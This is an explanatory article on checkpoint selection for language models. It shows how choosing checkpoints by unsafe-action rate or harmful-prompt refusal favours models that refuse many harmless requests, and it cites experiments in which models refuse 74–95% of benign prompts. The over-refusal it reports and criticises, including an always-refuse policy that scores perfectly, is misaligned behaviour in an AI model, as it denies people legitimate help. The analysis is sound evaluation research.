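# Choosing a model checkpoint by safety metrics, and how the choice can fall on a model that refuses everything

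## Checkpoints and the usual ways of choosing one

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output, and training changes them a little at every step. A run of a thousand steps can leave ten or thirty checkpoints. Although these come from the same data and settings, they behave differently, and a team releasing a model has to pick one.

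Teams save many checkpoints partly so that a crashed run can restart from the latest one, and partly so that they can choose among them. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, scored 1,038 checkpoints from 75 training runs. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

The best checkpoint is not always the last. A model that sees the same examples repeatedly starts to memorise their wording, which engineers call overfitting. Too large a step size can also ruin a run late in training. When O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the step size constant at the top of their range, the runs ended far worse than their own best checkpoints. Quality is even less steady when a model learns by trial and reward. According to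 Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, even checkpoints from nearby steps can differ sharply in quality.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then a jumble of governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, and there are roughly three kinds.

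Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a higher probability to each word in good answers written by people or by a stronger model. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which was preferred, and shifts the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received high rewards.

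OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model, in three stages, each of which produced its own series of checkpoints. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. They then trained a second model on contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

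### Policy, judge, and the two kinds of refusal

Researchers often call a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that maps each situation to an action or answer. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, write a language model's policy as π(y | x), the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The term suits agents particularly well, since they are models that work in many steps, such as running searches, editing files or sending messages.

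Measuring how safe a policy is requires a judge, the model or person who labels each response, for example as "refusal" or "compliance". Suppose a team gives one checkpoint 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The judge finds that the checkpoint refused 90 of the harmful requests, gave real help with something dangerous in six cases, and gave an answer too muddled to be useful in the other four. The checkpoint also refused eight of the harmless requests, including a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

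Harmful-prompt refusal (H) is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, which is 90% here. Benign refusal (B) is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which is 8%. B measures over-refusal, which means refusing requests that should have been answered. The unsafe-action rate is the share of test cases in which the model does something the test counts as unsafe. This rate is 6% on the harmful requests, lower than the 10% that the model did not refuse, because muddled answers count as neither refusals nor unsafe actions. For the same checkpoint, the rate is 3% over all 200 cases because the denominator also includes the harmless requests.

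A team uses a validation set to choose among checkpoints. A held-out set contains cases the team has used neither for training nor for choosing a checkpoint, though papers often call both sets "held-out".

### The last checkpoint and the lowest loss

The easiest rule is to keep the last checkpoint, since this requires no testing. But if training went wrong near the end, that checkpoint will be flawed too.

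The textbook alternative is validation loss. Take answers that the model did not train on, look up the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. A lower loss is better. The model processes existing answers instead of generating new ones, so computing the loss takes little enough compute that a team can do it every few steps.

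Validation loss measures only how well the model predicts one particular answer. A model that solves the problem in its own words can have a high loss, and a few tokens on which it is confidently wrong can outweigh many on which it is right. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models for 16 epochs (passes through the training data), although the models began to overfit by validation loss after the first, because further epochs improved the human ratings.

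Choosing an agent's checkpoint by loss can noticeably reduce its accuracy. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes models that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, while the most accurate checkpoint never came before the third. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

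Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*. They trained agents to answer questions about images with search tools, using several versions of the same training examples. L1 dropped the dead-end steps. L2a and L3a also merged parallel steps and rewrote the reasoning that went with them. They report that choosing by validation loss would have meant using step 600 for every method, but L2a and L3a did best at the final step, 1396.

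The paper's figures support a narrower claim. Step 600 had the lowest loss for L1, L2a and L3a. For the unedited examples and a cruder deletion method, the loss was slightly lower at step 200, but the team tested those two only at step 600. Using step 1396 instead of step 600 raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points for L2a and 0.7 for L3a, while the standard error of that average, taken over 1,101 questions, is about 1.4 points. L1's accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 600 to 45.1% at the end. The study is therefore stronger evidence against keeping the last checkpoint than against choosing by loss.

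The best case for choosing by loss comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who graded 224 fine-tuned models of about eight billion parameters on customers' tasks. When only step size and batch size varied, with the base model, dataset and tuning method fixed, lower loss went with better grades. The rank correlations ran from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The relation did not hold between model families or across epochs, and most checkpoint choices are between epochs. Loss reached its minimum at about two epochs and then rose through epoch eight, while the judged task score held or rose.

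The judge's approval was not independent evidence against the loss, because the training examples had been revised until they passed that same judge. On a separate test of general instruction-following, one of the models dropped from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. A team that relied on the task judge would have shipped the eight-epoch model and lost instruction-following ability, which it was not measuring.

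A team can also use the loss to decide when to end the run. Early stopping halts training once the validation metric has failed to improve for a set number of checks. Post-hoc selection lets the run finish and then picks from all the saved checkpoints. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods, testing each with loss and with the target metric as the criterion. Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence that loss is the better guide for smaller classifiers. In the Wikipedia runs, stopping at the first rise in loss would have been worse than choosing a bad checkpoint afterwards, because training would have ended before producing the best ones.

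### Why a small average error can hide a fatal one

An average error can hide a single serious mistake, which is easy to see with robots. A robot policy learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, and it is usually validated by the average distance between its predicted movements and the recorded ones. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) describes two imaginary policies on the same route. One follows the demonstration almost exactly except for a single movement that breaks a cup, while the other is slightly off throughout but completes the route.

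For example, over ten steps, policy A has an error of 1.0 at the fourth step, where it breaks the cup, and 0 at the other nine. Policy B has an error of 0.4 at every step. The mean squared error is 0.10 for A and 0.16 for B, so A scores better even though it breaks the cup. The average penalises B for deviations it can recover from. It also counts A's error as zero at steps five to ten, although after breaking the cup A would no longer be in the situations that the recording shows.

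RACE, the scoring method that Kim and colleagues propose, addresses both. A step scores 1 if its deviation is within a tolerance, which they estimate from how much successful demonstrations differ from one another in similar situations. Beyond the tolerance, the score decays exponentially. The method keeps a running product of the step scores and averages it over the steps. With a tolerance of 0.5, B scores 1 throughout. A's running product is 1 for three steps, then drops to e⁻¹ (about 0.37) and stays there, so its average is 0.56.

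In simulation, the team ranked 12 checkpoints in each of 80 runs. Squared error never ranked the best checkpoint first, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.22 with real success, so it tended to place better checkpoints lower. The correlation was 0.52 for training loss and 0.83 for RACE. Another experiment isolated the cause by adding mild noise to one policy throughout, and strong noise to a copy of it only at delicate moments, such as aligning a lid with a box. Squared error got worse by about 2.5% in both cases, but success fell by 4 points with the mild noise and by 40 with the strong noise.

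RACE also tracked success in later tests on a real robot arm, though with settings tuned to each task. In simulation, using shared settings lowered its correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. The robot arm tests took 1,800 trials, 30 for each checkpoint on each task, which shows why people want a substitute for trials. The paper still recommends a real trial of whichever checkpoint RACE picks.

### Stand-ins for human approval

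If the aim is answers that people like, a team can try to measure that. A reward model is a model trained to predict which answer people would prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and training minimised

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all the pairs, where r is the reward model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To choose a checkpoint, the team has it answer the validation prompts and averages the scores. Ouyang and colleagues picked their supervised model this way. The scoring itself is cheap once the reward model exists, but the model rests on tens of thousands of human rankings.

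Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", and InstructGPT shows one way the proxy can differ from the goal. The researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They therefore chose the supervised checkpoint using a score that reflected different priorities from those of the final evaluation.

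Preference accuracy, which needs no reward model, is the share of validation pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It is a natural check after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a reward model. DPO compares the policy π with the starting model π₀ and, in the notation of Tamine and colleagues, minimises −log σ(β[h(preferred) − h(rejected)]), where h = log(π/π₀) and β sets the scale. The check takes little compute because the model doesn't generate any text.

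However, only the difference between the two answers counts. Suppose they start out equally likely, and training makes the preferred answer a hundred times less likely and the rejected one a hundred thousand times less likely. The pair counts as correct, even though the probability the two answers lost has gone to some third answer that nobody has looked at. Tamine and colleagues used several reward models to work out how much each source of training data had contributed, and found that the result varied with the reward model. A ranking of checkpoints by one reward model could also depend on which reward model is used.

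Asking people directly is slow and expensive, and it still leaves some questions open. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 73% of the time. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writers intended. Early in the project they marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected group.

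An AI judge can compare checkpoints faster than people can. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare each checkpoint's answers with the previous one's on 253 validation examples. With that many examples, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so small, steady improvements or declines can go unnoticed over a series of comparisons.

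### Counting successes, and the hardest samples

For a model with a definite job, the obvious measure is how often it succeeds. But running an agent through whole tasks takes a lot of compute. For its experiments in a text-based household game, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports 16 checkpoints per run, each of which played 96 games eight times. Choosing one model therefore took 12,288 games, and there were 15 runs. Chen and colleagues were able to test only four checkpoints of each edited version.

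Averaging over several benchmarks can also hide large changes in individual scores. When Chen and colleagues put their baseline agent through a further round of preference training on the L1 examples, its four-benchmark average fell by 1.2 points, while its score on a set of very hard questions rose by 3 and its score on a search benchmark fell by 10.

Developers sometimes choose a checkpoint using results that are not in the published metrics. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens a coding agent's context by dropping what the agent does not need. Of the five candidate checkpoints, the final one imitated its teacher model most closely but dropped the least. The published metrics favoured step 2,200, yet the developers released step 2,000, the only checkpoint to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. They disclose this and warn that readers who repeat the published comparison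 will select step 2,200.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to choose checkpoints without validation. Reinforcement learning already records the reward for each answer to a training question and the probability the model assigned to each answer's words. Their method takes the questions from the last 100 steps before a checkpoint, keeps the few per cent on which the model was most uncertain, and averages their rewards. This adds almost no computation. With eight questions per step and a cut-off of 3%, the score is an average over 24 questions.

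Across three models, three training sets and four mathematics benchmarks, this rule came first or tied for first in 20 of 36 comparisons. Choosing by reward on a validation set won none of the 12 comparisons for one of the training sets. These results are encouraging but limited. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and the researchers tuned the cut-off on one of the four benchmarks they used to report results. The method counts as hard only the questions the model is unsure about, so a question the model gets wrong with full confidence never enters the score.

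### How much does choosing gain?

All these rules are meant to choose a better model than the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues tested whether they do so in supervised fine-tuning. They took finished runs with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each, mostly of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learning mathematics from small datasets. One rule chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers on the validation set. Another, which needs no answer key, chose the checkpoint that agreed most often with the most common answer among all the checkpoints of its run. A third chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss. They varied the size of the validation set from 32 examples to all they had (a little over 300 in mathematics) and scored each chosen checkpoint on separate questions. They then repeated the test on 12 new runs in commonsense reasoning, with up to 1,024 validation questions and a protocol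 they had fixed before training.

| Task and rule | Full validation set against 32 examples | Against lowest loss | Against last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, most correct answers | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, most agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics, lowest loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
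| Commonsense, most correct answers | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, most agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, lowest loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The figures are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. More validation data helped the two rules based on the model's own answers, and both did better than choosing by loss. Neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Over the original 75 runs, choosing by loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last checkpoint.

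The Wikipedia agents fit this pattern. In the 12 baseline runs for which *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* lists scores, the last checkpoint was never more than 1.2 points behind the best, which is less than the margin of error on a single score. The last checkpoint is still not always a safe choice, as what happened to L1 shows. The intervals are also wide enough to allow a small real gain from choosing a different checkpoint, and Chang and colleagues call the question unresolved.

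In their most useful experiment for anyone choosing a model, they divided the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 on the other, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was luck on the questions used for the choice.

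A checkpoint's measured score can be written as m = q + e, where q is how good the model really is for its purpose and e is everything else that affects the score. Picking the highest m favours a high e as much as a high q. A larger test shrinks the random part of e but not the systematic part. Policy A would still look better than policy B after a million demonstrations, and an eight-epoch model that has forgotten how to follow instructions would still score well with the task judge. Every criterion in use is a proxy, and choosing by it rewards whatever improves the proxy, wanted or not. This includes the unsafe-action rate, which a model can also improve by doing less.

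## How choosing by a safety rate selects models that refuse

An agent can do something unsafe only when it does something. The unsafe-action rate is therefore a product:

unsafe-action rate = share of requests acted on × share of those actions that are unsafe

Two hypothetical checkpoints, X and Y, receive the same 1,000 requests. X acts on 900 of them, and 36 of those actions (4%) are unsafe, which gives an unsafe-action rate of 3.6% of all requests. Y acts on only 100, and 20 of those actions (20%) are unsafe, which gives a rate of 2.0%. A team that picks the lower rate picks Y, even though Y's actions are five times as likely to be unsafe and it acts safely on only 80 requests, compared with 864 for X.

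If Y acts on one request in ten, it still beats X as long as fewer than 36% of its actions are unsafe. A model that acted on 3% of requests would beat X even if every action were unsafe. The limiting case is the always-refuse policy, a hypothetical model that refuses every request. Its unsafe-action rate is zero, which no real model can beat. It is the clearest example of a degenerate policy, one that scores well on a metric through trivial behaviour.

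Y does less harm than X over these 1,000 requests because it acts on fewer of them, but users will ask the team to make it act more often. If the team gets Y to act as often as X without changing the share of its actions that are unsafe, Y will take 180 unsafe actions per 1,000 requests.

Many safety tests consist entirely of harmful requests. On those, the product becomes

unsafe rate = (1 − H) × share of unrefused responses that are harmful

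The last factor is well below 1. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had annotators sort 44 responses in which a model had failed to refuse a harmful prompt effectively. Twenty-five gave harmful help, nine mixed a refusal with leaked content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user to something safe. If that mix stays roughly constant across checkpoints, the checkpoint with the lowest unsafe rate is the one with the highest H.

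### Teaching five models to refuse

Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models that can write Arabic, each with between three and nine billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3, and the Arabic-centred Fanar and ALLaM. They tested the models on AraSafe, a set of human-written prompts that did not appear in the training data. It contains 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. An AI judge decided whether each response was a refusal.

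In one experiment, every training example was a refusal. The researchers ran this as a diagnostic, to see what refusal training does when nothing holds it back. Qwen 7B changed as follows:

| Training step | B (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.2 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 92.0 |
| 15 | 38.6 | 98.0 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 30 | 85.4 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 94.9 | 100.0 |

The other models also shifted toward refusal, some of them faster. Llama and ALLaM refused practically everything by step 10, after only 320 training examples. A team choosing Qwen 7B's checkpoint by H would pick the one from step 100, which refuses 95% of harmless prompts.

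The mixed runs matter more, because nobody would train a product on refusals alone. Their training examples were 70% helpful answers to harmless requests and 30% refusals. Zbib and colleagues report three checkpoints for each model. The entries below give B / H in per cent, with the highest H of each run in bold.

| Model | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
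| ALLaM | step 50: 39.9 / **98.2** | step 100: 25.2 / 93.7 | step 200: 19.5 / 92.4 |
| Fanar | step 50: 13.2 / 86.5 | step 150: 19.5 / **92.0** | step 300: 13.1 / 88.3 |
| Llama | step 50: 35.1 / 96.7 | step 200: 42.4 / **97.4** | step 313: 37.1 / 96.4 |
| Qwen 3B | step 50: 24.6 / 93.0 | step 150: 36.0 / 95.5 | step 313: 35.6 / **96.2** |
| Qwen 7B | step 50: 26.1 / 95.3 | step 200: 39.8 / **97.7** | step 313: 32.6 / 96.7 |

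For four of the five models, the checkpoint with the highest H also has the highest B. For the fifth, Qwen 3B, the checkpoint with the highest H has a B within half a point of the highest. If H and B were unrelated, they would pick the same checkpoint for at least four of the five models about 5% of the time.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest H is a poor trade. Across the runs, its H was 0.7 to 5.8 points higher than that of the checkpoint in the same run that refused the fewest harmless prompts, but its B was 6.4 to 20.4 points higher. For Llama, the checkpoint with the highest H refused nine more harmful prompts and 790 more harmless ones.

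ALLaM's B halved between steps 50 and 200, so over-refusal also did not simply increase with training. Keeping the last checkpoint would have worked well, but choosing by H would have meant going back to the worst one.

The results come from one run per model, with three checkpoints each, so they can't establish how often the pattern occurs. The judge also made mistakes. On a balanced part of the human audit, the judge's labels gave a B of 16.7% and an H of 82.0%, while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. Errors of five to seven points matter to a team with a strict target, but they are too small to explain changes of 14 or 20 points in B.

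### Why the safety figures give no warning

Between steps 15 and 100 of the refusal-only run, Qwen 7B's H rose from 98 to 100 as the model refused 25 more harmful prompts. Over the same steps, it also began refusing about 6,100 more harmless prompts. A team watching only H would have thought the model was nearly finished and still improving slightly.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements, explains why the two rates behave so differently. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) both apply it to refusals. Suppose that every request gives the model some impression of how harmful it is. Harmful requests give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Each forms a bell curve of the same width, and the model refuses everything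 above a threshold. Two numbers then describe the model:

d′ = z(H) − z(B)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(B)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The separation, d′, measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold, c, measures how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses it, so a lower value means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

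For Qwen 7B, d′ rose from 1.9 before the refusal-only training to 2.3 at step 10, so the first few steps made the model better at recognising harmful requests. At steps 15 and 20, d′ was still 2.3, while c fell from −0.3 to −0.9 and then to −1.6. The model was refusing more readily without getting any better at recognising harm.

The mixed runs look much the same. All fifteen checkpoints have a d′ between 2.1 and 2.4, and it varies by at most about 0.15 within a run, while ALLaM's threshold moved by 0.6. So a team choosing among these checkpoints would mostly be choosing how readily the model refuses, rather than how well it separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

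With d′ fixed, H = Φ(d′ + z(B)), where Φ is the inverse of z. As B increases, H rises steeply at first and then levels off. For Qwen 7B, B rose 3.4 points for each extra point of H between steps 10 and 15, and about 16 points between steps 15 and 20. Always choosing the higher H therefore adds the most B per point of H when H is already highest.

Other ways of changing a single model's behaviour also move the threshold. According to their titles, the two signal-detection papers report this for a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and for a blank picture attached to the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusing. As steering gets stronger, the model refuses more of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates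 is widest at moderate strength and closes when steering is strong.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, for up to 12 epochs, and saved a checkpoint after each. By the fourth epoch of one run, the average unsafe-response rate on three general tests of harmful prompts had dropped from 26.26% to 0.14%. Refusals on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, had risen from 2% to 74%. The researchers call this configuration "a blunt refusal machine rather than a safer model", although it had the lowest rate of harmful responses.

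They also quote published results for ThinkSafe, an earlier method applied to the same base model. Its unsafe-response rates on the same three tests average 5.6%, and it refused 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The exact prompts and settings may have differed, but choosing by the unsafe rate alone would favor the model that refuses three-quarters of the harmless prompts, because its unsafe rate is forty times lower.

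López-Ávila and colleagues found that in some runs, later checkpoints refused fewer harmless prompts but gave more harmful responses. They recommend testing for both when choosing a checkpoint.

Models with similar safety scores can also differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two ways of hardening a model against harmful requests, which produced models that were about equally safe on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. On 1,000 harmless prompts picked because many models wrongly refuse them, one refused 66%, close to the figure for the original model, and the other refused 99%. A team with only the HarmBench scores would have little basis for choosing between them. *DOG-DPO* (2026) calls refusing more often on any input a "trivial failure mode", because it lowers the share of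 successful attacks without improving the model's alignment.

### More candidates, more refusal

The size of the problem depends on how many checkpoints a team compares. Suppose that B and H vary together across K checkpoints in a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Each checkpoint's B is then the average B, plus a part that follows H, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with H. Picking the highest H leaves the remainder at zero on average but selects strongly on the part that follows H. The expected result is

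expected B of the chosen checkpoint = average B + ρ × (standard deviation of B) × m

where m is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The table takes an average B of 15%, a standard deviation of 8 points and ρ = 0.8. The last column adds the expected gain in H if H has a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Checkpoints compared (K) | m | Expected B of the chosen one | Expected gain in H |
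|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 22% | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 27% | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 29% | 4.5 points |

These inputs are realistic for the mixed runs above. Once each model's average is subtracted, B and H correlate at 0.89 across the fifteen checkpoints, with standard deviations of about 6.7 and 2.1 points. The average B of 15% matches the five models' average before any of this training.

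The damage from searching grows fastest over the first few candidates. Going from one candidate to five adds seven points to B, and going from five to fifty adds another seven. K also includes every data mixture, learning rate and repeated run that the team compares by the same score. Zbib and colleagues made 130 training runs, and choosing among that many by H alone would select a model far into the tail.

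The formula probably overstates the effect for many checkpoints from one run, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and fifty of them count as fewer than fifty independent draws. It also treats the relationship between B and H as linear, although the real curve flattens near 100%. Random error in the measured H also weakens its correlation with B.

This effect depends on ρ being positive. If ρ were zero, picking the highest H would leave B at 15% on average, and if it were negative, the rule would reduce over-refusal.

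### Whether safety and over-refusal rise together

Comparisons of released models have produced conflicting results on whether safer models over-refuse more. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with public weights and found no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, meaning harmful answers to harmful prompts (r = −0.03). They concluded that the two failures are effectively independent. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested 24 models and found a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal. If safety reduces helpfulness, over-refusal should have a clearly negative correlation with harmful compliance and a positive one with safety scores, so only the SSP-Bench result fits that tradeoff.

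The definitions are too similar to explain the clash, since both studies use a judge to find harmful answers and neither requires a refusal for a response to count as safe. Definitions can change a ranking a great deal, though. Deniz and colleagues compared their safety ranking with an older leaderboard that averaged seven tests of refusal and two tests for harmful language in the output. The two rankings had almost no correlation (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was −0.02). With the refusal tests alone, τ was 0.67. A model that refuses produces little text for a language filter to score, and its scores on the two harmful-language tests tended to be low, so averaging them with the refusal scores cancelled out the signal.

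One model accounts for much of the audit's near-zero correlation. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, a large set of borderline requests, and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without it, the correlation is about −0.38, which points towards a trade-off. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.06, so this is weak evidence.

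The rate of harmful answers also can't fall below zero, and many models are already close to that. Of the 22 models whose OR-Bench results Al Hasan and Biswas list, ten gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the harmful prompts, and five of those gave none. Those five refused between 0.17% (Qwen 2.5 32B) and 10.38% (Llama 2 7B) of harmless prompts. When nearly half the models score almost perfectly, the test can't show a strong correlation, even if one exists. It also wouldn't help a team choose between Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 2 7B, because both have the same perfect score.

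The judges also add noise. The audit used two, whose scores correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but weakly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). If that disagreement is random, it would shrink a true correlation by about 40%.

SSP-Bench has the opposite bias. Its designers generated new prompts and favoured those that a panel of models disagreed on, so the safety scores spread from 51.7% to 99.4% and there is no floor. But prompts that divide models are likely to be borderline cases, where the result depends mostly on how readily each model refuses. Ordinary traffic contains more requests that are obviously harmful or obviously fine.

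The 0.84 also depends heavily on a few related models. Across all 24 models in the published results, the rank correlation is about 0.77. Seven of these models, five from the Qwen 3.5 family and OpenAI's two open-weight models, score at least 97% on safety and refuse between 13% and 22% of harmless prompts. Without those seven, the correlation falls to about 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 93.2% on safety and refuses only 3.2% of harmless prompts, so a model can score high on safety without a high B.

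A floor in the safety scores and borderline prompts can't fully explain a weak correlation between violations and over-refusal. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless versions of the same instructions. The share of harmful instructions that led to a violation of medical ethics ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, wide enough for a correlation to appear. Yet the rank correlation between violations and over-refusal was only −0.10.

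Within model families, however, the versions with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions. The correlation was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. These groups are small, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers report it for only two families. Still, it suggests that the relationship depends on which models a study compares.

Signal detection theory gives a reason. Rearranging the two definitions gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(B) = −d′/2 − c, so the covariance of z(H) and z(B) is

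variance of c − ¼ × variance of d′

H and B rise together when models differ mainly in their threshold. But when models differ mainly in how well they recognise harm, the better ones have a higher H and a lower B, which pushes their correlation towards negative. A study of unrelated models contains both kinds of difference, and their effects on the correlation can cancel out. In an extreme case from the robot study, Llama 3.2 3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, more than any other model, and still committed violations on over 60% of the harmful ones.

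Checkpoints from one run share their starting model and data, so their d′ is less likely to differ than that of separate models. The Arabic experiments used the same prompts to test both different models and checkpoints from the same run. Before training, the correlation between B and H across the five models was only 0.34. Fanar had a d′ of 1.2, against 1.9 to 2.1 for the others, and did worse than Llama on both measures. Within the mixed runs, where d′ barely changed, the correlation was 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas may well be right that a released model's over-refusal is a poor guide to its safety compared with a rival's, but their result is of little use to a team choosing among checkpoints of its own model.

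B and H are often positively correlated within one model, but not always, since training can also damage d′. In another experiment, Zbib and colleagues applied DPO to Llama twice, with the training examples in a different order each time. One run ended with a B of 29.5% and an H of 94.9%, the other with a B of 74.8% and an H of 89.3%. Choosing by H would have picked the model that was better on both measures. Nakao and Takemoto saw a similar mismatch when they added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of MedGemma 4B, a medical model. Its refusals of harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, while its violation rate on harmful ones stayed above 70%. A team can tell whether B rises with H only by measuring both.

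## How training produces models that refuse too much

Training easily produces checkpoints that refuse too much, because refusing is much simpler to learn than answering. A model can respond to almost any request with "Sorry, I can't help with that", but a helpful answer has to fit the question.

### Why models learn to refuse so quickly

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) examines two models' responses to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of the responses to harmless instructions, but half of Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

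The researchers then tested whether a model learns a stock refusal differently from an arbitrary sentence. They trained a model on harmful and harmless instructions, and paired the harmful ones with one of three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe response written for that request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast. Within roughly 100 steps it reproduced either one almost word for word, even for harmful instructions it had not trained on. It matched the tailored responses much less closely, but that comparison is less informative because the test measured word overlap, and a good response can be worded in many ways.

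They also measured the gradient, which determines how a training example changes the model's parameters. On the same harmful prompts, its size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for the tailored responses. The model initially gave the fixed sentences a very low probability, so each example produced a large gradient. Every example also had the same target words, so the gradients probably reinforced one another. The measurement covers only four prompts and the model's final layer, but it is consistent with the learning curves.

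Learning a refusal quickly does not by itself cause over-refusal. In the paper's main experiments, each model trained on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The Llama model trained on stock refusals then refused 9.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the one trained on tailored refusals refused 9.6%, a difference of one prompt in 250.

Tailoring did make the refusals last longer. After further training on about 7,500 mathematics problems, refusals of harmful test prompts fell from 68% to 34% with tailored responses, and from 61% to 16% with stock ones. B seems to depend more on the harmless examples than on the wording of the refusals. Without harmless examples, as in the refusal-only runs, the data doesn't show the model when not to refuse.

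### How many refusals to include

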